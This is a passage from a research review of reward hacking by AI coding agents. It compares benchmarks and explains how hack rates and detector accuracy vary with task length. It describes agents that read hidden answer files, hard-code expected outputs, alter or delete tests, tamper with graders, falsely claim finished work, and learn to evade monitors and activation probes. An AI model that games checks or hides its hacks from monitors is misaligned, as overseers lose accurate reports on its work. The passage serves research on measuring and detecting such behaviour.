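| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |

The extra tool calls could explain the whole increase for o1, o4-mini, o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and most of it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. The other six models hacked 1 to 3 percentage points more than predicted from exposure. Their results are better evidence that harder work itself encourages hacking, although Thaman warns that such increases are not statistically significant for individual models with near-zero rates. The prediction is also based on the length of honest runs, and hacked runs may be shorter. The hard versions also add hidden checks, so the earlier problem with the fifth subtask applies here too.

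Wordle, one of 21 text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, separates difficulty from length more cleanly. The paper puts the games inside a mock file system with planted loopholes, such as a file that contains the answer, a bug in the game's code, or an opponent's private instructions. Software flags when an agent uses one. Cutting the number of guesses from six to two makes Wordle harder without adding game turns, and looking through files doesn't use a guess. Most models still hacked more as the games became harder, so extra steps can't be the only cause. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had just 10 runs.

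The experimenters also varied the difficulty of the hack. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the location of the answer file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys, with the key in another folder. Hacking fell as the file became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked every time at the easiest level and never at any other. The two experiments fit Thaman's idea that agents weigh the effort of a hack against the effort of honest work. Both kinds of effort can change as a chain gets longer, because later subtasks may be harder and the agent is already familiar with the files.

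How often a model hacks depends heavily on the loophole. Across all the games, the average hacking rates of 12 models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok read the hidden answer in 56.3% of the runs where it was available, but never edited an opponent's instructions. If a chain adds a new kind of loophole at a particular length, one model's hacking rate could therefore jump while another's stays the same.

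### After the first hack

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also tested whether one hack leads to another. Three models each completed 20 runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, with the answer file available and memory of the earlier games. The models often won and lost several games before finding the file. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again in later games, and its hack rate after a first hack was well above its overall rate.

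The result has at least two explanations. An agent that has found the answer file can go straight to it next time, so the second hack takes less effort than the first. Alternatively, some runs may be more prone to hacking from the start, and a first hack merely identifies them. Suppose half the runs have a 90% chance of a hack in every game and the other half have a 5% chance. The overall rate is 47.5%, but after a hack in the first game, the chance of one in the second is 85.5%, even though no hack influences any other.

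Random assignment can rule out that second explanation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by a forbidden cheat. On the first problem, some agents saw a record in which a teammate's cheat had earned acceptance, while others saw an empty record. All agents then got a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others.

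When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% versus 32%). This suggests that most of the effect depends on seeing the earlier conversation. The initial influence was a teammate's cheat, so the experiment only partly represents an agent that discovers a hack by itself. But in another of Vaid's experiments, 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt, so an agent's own history can have a similar effect.

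Copying also depends on whether the earlier cheat succeeded. It fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. A chain that grades each subtask before the next one begins may therefore encourage repeated hacking more than one that grades only at the end. But cheating doesn't always carry over. In a separate experiment with networks of agents, where no submission was labeled as accepted, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

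Ordinary mistakes show a similar pattern. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. The task did not require information from far back, so this remedy would be harder to apply when later subtasks build on earlier ones.

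When a single hack is enough to finish the task, it can make further hacks less likely. *BenchShield* found hacks in 314 of 456 attempts, and 80 of those attempts contained more than one exploit. If separate exploits occurred independently and at the same rate in every attempt, about 148 would have contained more than one. Differences between tasks would normally raise that number, so the shortfall suggests agents often stop looking once they have an exploit that works. In the Wordle runs, by contrast, each new game gave the agent another reason to cheat.

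### Why dependence breaks the exposure model

Repeated hacking violates the exposure model's assumption that steps are independent. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding the answer file in each game and uses it in every game from then on. Over ten games, the share of runs with at least one hack is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} = 40\%$$

as the exposure model would predict from the 5% chance. But an experimenter who doesn't know that chance has to estimate it. If they divide the number of hacked games by the number of games played, they get 24%, because each discovery leads to a string of repeats. Putting 24% into the formula predicts that 93% of runs will contain a hack, more than twice the true figure.

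This error could make longer runs look safer than expected even if the agent behaves no more safely in them. It may also contribute to the shortfall in Thaman's chains, although agents there might not have remembered one separately scored subtask when they began another.

Repeats also make a data set look larger than it is. Twenty runs of ten games give 200 games, but if the outcomes within each run have a correlation of $\rho$, the data are worth only about

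$$\frac{200}{1+9\rho}$$

independent games. With $\rho$ at 0.5, that is 36. An analysis of chains should therefore treat the whole chain as the unit, or allow for correlation between its subtasks.

Estimating the chance of a hack from first hacks alone keeps repeated hacks from distorting the estimate. For each game, the experimenter takes the runs with no earlier hack and records the share that hack in that game. If that share stays constant across games, the exposure formula gives the correct hack rate per run, however often agents hack again. The late first hacks in Wordle could occur with a constant share, since at 15% per game about half the runs would still have no hack after four games.

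On command-line tasks, the chance per step of a first hack appears to fall as a run continues. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open, and recorded every access to them. Five models attempted 89 tasks after a general warning to avoid unintended solutions. Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. Given the hack rates under that warning, only about 30% would have come that early if the chance per step were constant.

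Roth and colleagues say this timing result comes from 160 runs, but their detailed results list only 113 hacked runs under the same warning, so the exact share is uncertain. Agents probably look around the file system when they start, which would explain the early peak. If so, giving an agent more steps on the same task would add fewer hacks than the exposure model predicts, while giving it a new subtask with new files to explore might cause another peak.

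Chained experiments could separate these effects by running every chain in two ways. In the first, a single agent keeps its whole conversation across all subtasks. In the second, a fresh copy of the model starts each subtask with only the files it needs. The work, loopholes and number of subtasks are the same, so a higher hack rate in the first version would come from what the agent carries forward. If the hack rate still rises with chain length in the second version, the cause would have to be the subtasks themselves or the files that earlier copies left behind.

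## What existing agent benchmarks show across short and long tasks

Thaman could choose the length of each chain, but in most agent benchmarks each task's length is fixed, so a researcher can only sort the tasks by length and compare their hack rates. Long tasks also differ from short ones in their graders, their loopholes and the chance of finishing honestly, so any trend in hack rates reflects these differences as well as length. The benchmarks are still useful because their tasks are far longer than Thaman's 15-minute runs and closer to the work that developers want agents to do.

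### Visible and hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, coding agents write 30 programs from scratch. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests to run as it works. A second, hidden set tests the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query.

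*SpecBench* gives each program $c$ a "reward hacking gap",

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

where $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that the program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ is the share of hidden tests. One database passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among programs over 25,000 lines. The abstract says the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper puts the figure at about 27 points and applies it to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so the trend describes the worst runs. The average gap also grows with code size, but the paper gives no rate for it.

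The trend has an R² of 0.21, so program size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. *SpecBench* calls lines of code a coarse proxy because some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some large ones split easily into parts.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of runs. The paper reports 2,046 runs, although its counts for the three coding agents add up to 1,912. All runs on one task share the same program size, so the slope depends on about 30 sizes (the full task list has 31 entries). If the gaps of two runs on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the data set would be equivalent to about 59 independent runs. Only the kernel is longer than 60,000 lines, so that one task strongly affects the fitted line.

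Longer programs also have fewer visible tests per line of code. By the paper's averages, the shortest group has 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines and the longest has 54 for 45,600, so coverage falls from about ten tests per thousand lines to about one. A short program with coverage that low might show just as large a gap, but the benchmark doesn't include one. Hiding most of the visible tests for the short programs would be an easy way to find out.

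The programming language changes too. Seven of the nine shortest programs are in Python, while all but one of the programs in the longest group are in C and none are in Python. The same work usually takes more lines in C than in Python, and a single memory error can crash an otherwise correct C program.

### What the gap counts

Nearly every run passed nearly all the visible tests, so $s_{\text{val}}$ is close to 1 and the gap is roughly $1 - s_{\text{test}}$, the failure rate on the hidden tests. Larger programs are harder to get right, so an agent that never cheated could still produce the upward trend.

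The programs that the team inspected by hand fit this reading. Deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent wrote each feature as separate code that passed its own tests but shared no information with the other features. In the database with the 65-point gap, the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had created. A designer would reject that program, but the agent may have done its best, and *SpecBench* says this was not deliberate hacking.

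Claude's C Compiler, which was developed outside *SpecBench* and not tuned for it, shows how ordinary development can leave a gap between visible and hidden test scores. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line program under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from faulty input, such as a function call with too many arguments, which the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. Because 61 of the 299 hidden tests check for such errors, a compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never reported an error would fail about 20% of them. *SpecBench* describes the case as reward hacking under human guidance, but it could equally be an omission that nobody had tested for.

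If thin testing caused most of the gap, adding visible tests that combine features should close it. The team tried this while keeping the hidden tests the same. On one database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which is one failure out of 11 hidden tests. On the C compiler, it grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on tightly connected code. On several other tasks, it barely changed. Agents seem to benefit from better tests when they can already write the program and lack only the feedback.

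Weaker models, as measured by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had larger gaps than stronger ones. This would be expected if the gap mostly reflects failed attempts at honest work, and it provides little evidence about which models are more willing to cheat.

The most extreme exploit also came from the C compiler task. The coding agent Codex stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs and looked them up, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This is the same single-step hack as the hard-coded list in the triangle exercise, on a much larger scale. Codex used a familiar hack even though the task was very long, as the ordinary-hacks view predicts.

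### More steps on the same program

*SpecBench* also measured the gap as agents spent more steps on each program. A search loop repeatedly prompts the coding agent for a new version and selects which version to develop further. This comparison keeps the program, its language and its tests fixed, so it isolates the effect of extra steps better than the trend across program sizes does.

More steps did not reliably close the gap. The average gap over the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout, and it rose after longer search for two of the three search strategies. The 90th percentile of the gap stayed high and often grew. With the coding agent Claude Code, the gap varied little by strategy, staying between 43 and 48 points under all three.

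The lookup-table compiler shows how longer searches can favour hacks. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search loop, AIDE, selects by visible score, so it chose the lookup table. Each extra step gives the loop another chance to find a version that scores well for the wrong reason, and the selection rule then keeps it. This optimisation pressure doesn't involve the model's training or the time horizon over which that training counted reward.

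In an earlier study by the same team, which the paper includes as an appendix, three models tried to speed up 43 pieces of GPU code, with 100 steps per attempt. The agent saw how fast the code ran in isolation, but the speed of a whole training run using the code was hidden. The study counted a hack when the visible speed improved and the hidden speed did not, or when the hidden evaluation failed. The hack rate rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

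That is a large rise, but the exposure model predicts a larger one, from 26.4% to 95%. The slope on the log scale is 0.45, well below 1. Differences between tasks could lower the slope, and so could the search loop, which can remove a task from the count by replacing a hacked version with a better one. The exposure model cannot represent this replacement.

The count also includes some honest work, because code can run faster in isolation without speeding up a training run that spends most of its time elsewhere. The rates were sensitive to small changes in the set-up. When the team prompted the agent at random moments to check its earlier work for signs of hacking, the overall rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5% with a 15% chance of a prompt at each step, but stayed near 80% with a 10% or 20% chance. Nobody has explained why only the middle value helped, which is a reason for caution about any single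 curve from this study.

### A benchmark with only long tasks

*SWE-Marathon* looks for deliberate exploits instead of failed hidden tests. Its 20 tasks include rewriting large software systems in another language and building a working copy of a commercial web service. Experts estimated that each task would take a human 40 to 400 hours, and agents had 2 to 10 hours. Each of 13 combinations of a model and a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory) ran five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs.

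A language model then read the full record of every run and assigned a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant the agent had taken at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the grader. A score of 0.85 or more meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. By these thresholds, agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. The graders caught all 132 submitted exploits.

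Submission rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and none for MiniMax M2.7. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted nine bypasses in 100 runs but submitted only one.

These are lower bounds, because the audit can find only exploits that leave a trace in the record or trigger one of the graders' alarms. *SWE-Marathon* says the audit would miss an agent that silently fitted its program to the visible tests. *SpecBench* measures something close to this, so the two benchmarks count largely different things. Comparing a *SpecBench* gap for a short program with a *SWE-Marathon* rate for a long one would therefore not show a trend with task length.

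*SWE-Marathon* also cannot show by itself whether hacking is more common on long tasks than on short ones, because it has no short tasks. Suppose that its typical task takes 100 hours of expert work. Its overall hack rate of 10.2% would then be equally consistent with two explanations. Task length may make no difference, in which case one-hour tasks would also have a rate of 10.2%. Alternatively, risk may accumulate evenly over the hours, as in an exposure model, in which case the rate for a one-hour task would be about 0.1%.

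The tenfold range of expert times allows a comparison within the benchmark, but the paper doesn't report reward-hacking rates by expert time. With only 20 tasks, differences in their loopholes could easily obscure the effect of task length. A separate analysis of ten of the tasks suggests this would happen. It attributes 81 of 526 failed runs to reward hacking, and 68 of those 81 came from four tasks.

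Two tasks in that analysis are useful to compare because each had 61 failed runs. In one, agents write a tool that analyses Java code and matches the answers of an existing tool. In the other, they look for good alignments between protein networks. Agents often ran out of time on both (24 and 29 runs), but reward hacking caused 25 failures on the Java task and none on the network task. The Java task has stored answers that the grader must protect from tampering, while the network task has no visible tests and gave agents less to exploit. Two tasks prove little, but the difference in hacking is hard to attribute to length.

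Reward hacking's share of GPT-5.5's failures also varied with the scaffold, from 24% under Codex to 57% under a simpler scaffold called Terminus 2. The median run was shorter under Terminus 2, at 0.4 million tokens compared with 4.8 million. Hacking may again have shortened the runs, or the simpler scaffold may have left the model less able to do the work honestly. Both percentages are shares of failed runs, so they are not hack rates for all runs.

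### What the released records could show

*SWE-Marathon* has released the records of its runs, which contain more information about length than the paper reports. The most useful addition would be the step at which each agent first tried to cheat. In one attempt to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing computer clusters, the agent decided after about 25 steps that the honest work was infeasible and turned its attention to the grader. An agent on the C compiler task gave up on missing language features at around step 513 and began to fake the expected results. Another, working on an interpreter for WebAssembly code, planned its exploit at step 1,505, after much honest work.

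Many runs end before step 1,505, so an analyst would have to estimate the chance of a first hack at each point from the runs still going, as with the series of Wordle games. If that chance rose late in a run, agents might be cheating as they get stuck. If it fell, as it seemed to in Roth and colleagues' work, the riskier period would be the early search through the files.

An analyst could also use the records to separate single-step hacks from multi-step ones by listing the actions each submitted exploit depended on and checking whether any of them would have passed the grader alone. Many of the 132 cases probably involve preparation over several steps, since *SWE-Marathon* describes exploits that tampered with the build process or replaced tools the grader relied on. But a high share of multi-step hacks would not show that training for distant reward produced them.

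Even if someone read the records carefully, the reward-hacking rates they found might be lower than on long tasks that nobody has hardened. Before release, the team had adversarial agents search for exploits and patched the 12 that the project's history records, so the remaining loopholes are those the search missed.

### Similar lengths with very different rates

Results for Anthropic's Claude models suggest that task length is a poor predictor of hacking from one benchmark to another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, where agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Some of those tasks would take a human weeks. The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* are of similar length, but the next version of the model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempted an exploit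 in 5% of runs. The models are not identical, but a sixteenfold difference at similar lengths must come largely from something other than length.

A benchmark of shorter tasks can also have the higher rate of reward hacking. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had an auditor model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, where agents make changes to existing software. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. On the much longer tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, the same model attempted an exploit in 9% of runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Cursor's is a share of successful runs and *SWE-Marathon*'s is a share of all runs. The benchmarks also differ in how likely it is that an agent can find a published fix to copy, since one is more likely to exist for a past change to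 a public project than for a task written for a new benchmark.

Differences in agents' access to the scoring code can also look like an effect of task length. In June 2025, METR's post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported far more hacking on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, than on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. RE-Bench problems are designed to take an expert about a day, while many HCAST tasks take minutes, so length could be part of the reason. But agents could generally read the scoring code on RE-Bench and usually could not on HCAST, which METR considered the likely explanation. Comparing RE-Bench with only the longest HCAST tasks would test this, because the tasks would be similar in length but still differ in access to the scoring code.

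METR's later *Progress Report* (2026) looks more directly at long tasks. It states that agents hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on tasks that take humans many hours. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Neither finding separates the effect of task length from that of difficulty. The cheating rate is also a share of apparently successful runs, so it can rise when honest successes become less common, even if agents cheat no more often.

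Few long tasks are available for comparing short and long tasks. The suite behind METR's time-horizon estimates has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a human eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Cheating in this suite can change a model's overall estimate. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

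FrontierSWE, a benchmark that the company Proximal introduced in April 2026, has even longer runs. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents average 11 hours per task and fail almost all of the tasks. *SWE-Marathon* reports that agents on FrontierSWE tried to evade the grader and retrieve existing solutions, and that prompt instructions were not enough to prevent hacking in runs of several hours. Unlike *SWE-Marathon*, FrontierSWE tells agents their time budget. An agent that knows it can't finish in time might turn to a shortcut sooner, so the two benchmarks could give different hack rates even with the same tasks.

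The second version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, appeared in September 2026 with 34 tasks and a 20-hour budget for each. Because every task has the same budget, comparing them can't show the effect of a longer episode. Rerunning some tasks with budgets of 2 and 5 hours would show it, and would cost less than the original runs.

Terminal Wrench, a 2026 data set by Ivan Bercovich and colleagues, contains 331 tasks with graders that agents can cheat and 3,632 records of agents doing so. *SWE-Marathon* reports that over 15% of the tasks in five command-line benchmarks had such graders. Terminal Wrench relies on prompting agents to look for hacks, so the number of exploits is weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat unprompted. But if someone added the length of each task, the data could show whether longer tasks more often have weak graders. That would be a first step toward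 counting opportunities to hack, a missing denominator for hacking rates.

No AI laboratory's system card from 2026 is known to break down hack rates by task length. System cards, which accompany new models and report test results, would be a natural place for this data. A developer could publish it without revealing its tasks by giving the number of runs and hacks for each range of human completion time and stating whether the agent could see the scoring code.

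None of these sources varies the optimisation horizon, so none can test the central prediction of the distinct-danger view. The table lists what each one does vary. "Neither" in the last column means both views could explain the result equally well.

| Source | What varies | What changes along with length | Which view it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpecBench*, across programs | Reference solution, from 1,500 to 110,000 lines | Difficulty, visible tests per line, programming language | Neither, because most of the gap is failed honest work |
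| *SpecBench*, across search steps | Steps spent on the same program | Number of versions from which the loop selects the best visible score | Ordinary hacks, weakly: more steps bring more chances to select a hack |
| *SWE-Marathon* | Model, scaffold and task, with every task long | Loopholes, visible tests and difficulty differ between tasks | Ordinary hacks, weakly: hacking clusters in tasks with more to exploit |
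| METR's 2025 post | Set of tasks | Access to the scoring code | Ordinary hacks, if access explains the difference |
| METR, 2026 | Human time that tasks take | Difficulty, and the number of honest successes in the denominator | Neither |
| FrontierSWE | Task, with the same 20-hour budget in version 2 | Difficulty and type of work | Neither |
| Terminal Wrench | Task and its grader | Unknown, since nobody has matched the loopholes to task length | Neither, but it could help to count opportunities |

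## Detecting hacks that the reward does not register

A successful hack earns high reward, so the reward alone can't reveal it. To count hacks, an experimenter needs a held-out detector, a check that the agent cannot see and that never affects its reward. Hack rates from different detectors, such as the hidden tests in *SpecBench* and the judge in *SWE-Marathon*, are hard to compare. A detector may also become less accurate as runs get longer, which can create a false trend with task length or hide a real one.

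### Why the detector has to stay out of the reward

Developers will usually want to penalise a hack they can detect, but training may then teach the agent to hide it, as in Farquhar and colleagues' ransomware example. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that penalising a model for signs of hacking in its written reasoning could fail to stop the hacking and instead lead the model to obscure its reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite later work suggesting that the same problem can occur with monitors that read only a model's output.

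In experiments with a small coding model that could overwrite the function running its tests, researchers penalised hacks flagged by a language-model judge or by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, but most runs still ended in hacking. With the judge, models added an explanation after the code in 29% of hacks, versus 5% in runs without a monitor. With the probe, models first settled on hacks that it already missed, then shifted their internal activations so that the probe's score fell.

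A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would suppress hacking during training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit, whereas a real monitor tends to repeat its mistakes.

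Agents trained with a long optimisation horizon might learn to evade a shared monitor better than agents trained with a short horizon. If the experimenter then used that monitor to measure hacking, the long-horizon agents could appear to hack less.

Even when the detector is not part of the reward, developers who adjust the training until the measured hack rate falls, or release whichever version scores best, also select for agents whose hacks the detector misses. They can reduce this risk by using one detector for these decisions and a different kind for the final measurement. Two language-model judges may be too similar, since the same explanation could fool both.

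*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward function stays effective as agents become more capable. A detector that nobody trains against can also become outdated, because stronger agents may find hacks its designers never considered.

### Hidden tests and rules over logs

Hidden tests take little effort to run, and they check the result without tracking how the agent reached it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them with other detectors on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Agents could read and edit the visible tests, but 30% of the tests, up to ten, stayed hidden. A solution that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one counted as a possible hack.

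On the 145 problems with fair tests, Anthropic's agent Claude Code produced six such solutions. Human reviewers found that one contained hard-coded answers, three used a shortcut that works for many but not all inputs, and two were honest attempts. Three other shortcut solutions passed all the hidden tests. Most of the agent's hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to passing runs would have missed them. *hacktrace* (2026), which detects coding shortcuts from a model's internal activations, similarly concludes that a detector should learn from what agents attempted, not whether it worked.

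Rules over action logs, like Thaman's, apply to every command in the same way, so a forbidden command is no harder to find in a long run than in a short one. They miss unfamiliar hacks and can also flag harmless actions. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, Google's Gemini CLI several times deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up, and its solution was correct each time.

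Rules also depend on what the log records. *BenchShield* collects evidence from the agent's transcript and from the system running the evaluation, such as what the grader received. In its developers' own comparison, it was 96% accurate at identifying whether agents had used an exploit, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript.

Even a complete log can leave it unclear whether an action was a hack. In one of *BenchShield*'s cases, an agent had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. It downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository and submitted groups copied from them. The submission had the right format and reached the grader by the permitted route, so a reviewer could identify the hack only by knowing that the downloaded files contained the answers.

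### Planted exploits and impossible tasks

An experimenter can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, for example, records every use of its planted exploits but doesn't count hacks that its designers did not plan. If short and long tasks contain the same planted exploits, the detector should record their use equally well at both lengths.

Another approach is to make honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a function to return 5 when the specification implies 4. They instructed agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had violated those instructions. With one expected result altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench,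 which involve changes to real software, but 2.9% of those based on short contest problems.

The pass rate misses failed attempts to cheat, and it measures only how agents behave when they can't succeed honestly. It also depends heavily on the prompt. On one set of contest problems, changing the prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Gabor and colleagues add that some of the cheating consisted of correcting a faulty test, which a user might welcome.

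These tasks can also be used to study length without a judge. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback, the average cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. An experimenter could similarly vary the step limit and plot the pass rate. Comparing different tasks would be less informative, because agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even an agent looking for a shortcut may need longer to understand the code on a harder task.

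### Language-model judges

A language-model judge can detect hacks that nobody planted or wrote a rule for. Gabor and colleagues gave GPT-5 each problem and the agent's final solution. Across 308 submissions, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones and missed two of the 12 true hacks (16.7%). The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity, the share of hacks it catches, runs from 52% to 98%.

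Reviewers checked the flagged solutions and some others by hand but assumed the rest were honest, so a hack that every detector missed would have counted as honest work. The measured rate also depended on the definition of a hack. The judge flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as strict reward hacking, but 25.3% when shortcut solutions also counted.

Gabor and colleagues compare these results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which found hacks in 18 of 789 runs. METR's judge missed 16.7% of hacks and raised false alarms on 4.6% of honest runs. When hacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of the flags false. With those error rates, a judge would flag about 50 of 789 runs containing 18 hacks, and about 35 of those flags would be false.

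Judges did worse in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), which tested them on TRACE, a set of 517 coding conversations with simulated tool use. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and software engineers checked them. Of the 517, 249 contained no hacks. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 63% when it could compare several conversations and 45% when it judged them one at a time.

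The paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but it is a macro F1 score, which averages performance on hacked and clean conversations, so it can't be used as a sensitivity. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when judging conversations one at a time, but it missed a large share of the hacks.

Deshpande and colleagues found that judges were good at identifying altered tests but poor at identifying hacks that depended on context, such as leaked information or misuse of a tool. Judges also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the conversation accepted the result or the agent was open about the flaw. The conversations average 26 messages, and the main results don't separate short conversations from long ones.

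### Judges on longer transcripts

The newer *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how accurate judges are on longer transcripts. It tested six judges on transcripts from six public data sets, two of which, TRACE and METR's MALT, contain long sessions where agents use tools over many turns. The table shows accuracy for the five judges that covered all six data sets, using the same threshold throughout.

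| Judge | Other four data sets | MALT and TRACE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | −15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | −13.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | −10.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | −12.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | +9.4 |

For the first four judges, sensitivity fell by 25 to 28 points. The data sets also differ in their tasks, kinds of hack, format and labelling, so Quan and colleagues do not attribute the gap to length. They excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. Their counts imply that all 153 of these came from MALT and made up more than a quarter of its runs. Accuracy on the longest sessions could therefore be lower than the table shows.

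Detection drops similarly on the impossible tasks. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as judges to look for cheating in runs that had passed. The judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files. Some agents misled the judge by claiming to have preserved compatibility with older code. The two sets of tasks differ in complexity as well as in the length of the record.

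*The Oversight Gap* (2026) isolates the effect of length better, though it studies safety monitors in general rather than reward hacking. It varied sessions from 2 to 64 turns and found that two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short sessions did not predict this drop.

Judges also rely on what agents write about their own actions. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), the data set of command-line tasks with graders that agents can cheat, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of hacks when the records included the agent's commentary, but only 44% when they contained just the commands and their results. These rates are for a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest records. If long-horizon training made agents write less about their plans, the detected hack rate could fall even if they hacked just as often.

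### How detector errors change a trend

Suppose agents hack in 10% of short runs and 18% of long ones. If the detector catches 90% of the hacks in short runs and 50% in long runs, and raises no false alarms, it reports

$$0.9 \times 10\% = 9\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 18\% = 9\%$$

The true rate has nearly doubled, but the charted rate is flat. Sensitivity could plausibly fall this much, since Zhong and colleagues found a similar drop between contest problems and SWE-bench tasks.

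False alarms can have the opposite effect. Suppose a judge reads a transcript in segments and has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. For a run with 40 segments, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{40} = 18\%$$

An agent that never hacks would then appear to hack in 0.5% of one-segment runs and 18% of 40-segment runs. The detector's mistakes follow the exposure model, so they give a slope of exactly 1 on the log scale. An experimenter could easily mistake that slope for evidence of a constant chance of hacking at each step.

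If the experimenter knows the detector's error rates, they can correct the observed rate. Let $h$ be the true hack rate, $q$ the share of runs that the detector flags, $S$ its sensitivity and $C$ its specificity, the share of clean runs that it leaves unflagged. The flags consist of detected hacks and false alarms:

$$q = Sh + (1-C)(1-h)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$h = \frac{q-(1-C)}{S+C-1}$$

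For example, suppose a detector flags 40 of 200 long runs, or 20%, and has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% at that length. The estimated hack rate is

$$\frac{0.20-0.05}{0.60+0.95-1} = 27\%$$

or about 55 runs. The detector caught about 33 of these, and the other seven flags were false alarms.

The corrected hack rate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the 60% comes from finding 30 of 50 known hacks, its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 74%. The estimated hack rate could then be anywhere from 22% to 38%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other numbers. The formula can also give a negative rate when the detector flags fewer runs than expected from false alarms alone, which means the data can't distinguish the hack rate from zero.

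Reviewers who correctly judge every flagged run remove the false alarms, so the formula reduces to the confirmed rate divided by $S$. But reviewing only flagged runs doesn't reveal missed hacks, so a drop in sensitivity can still hide a rise in hacking.

### Measuring accuracy at each length

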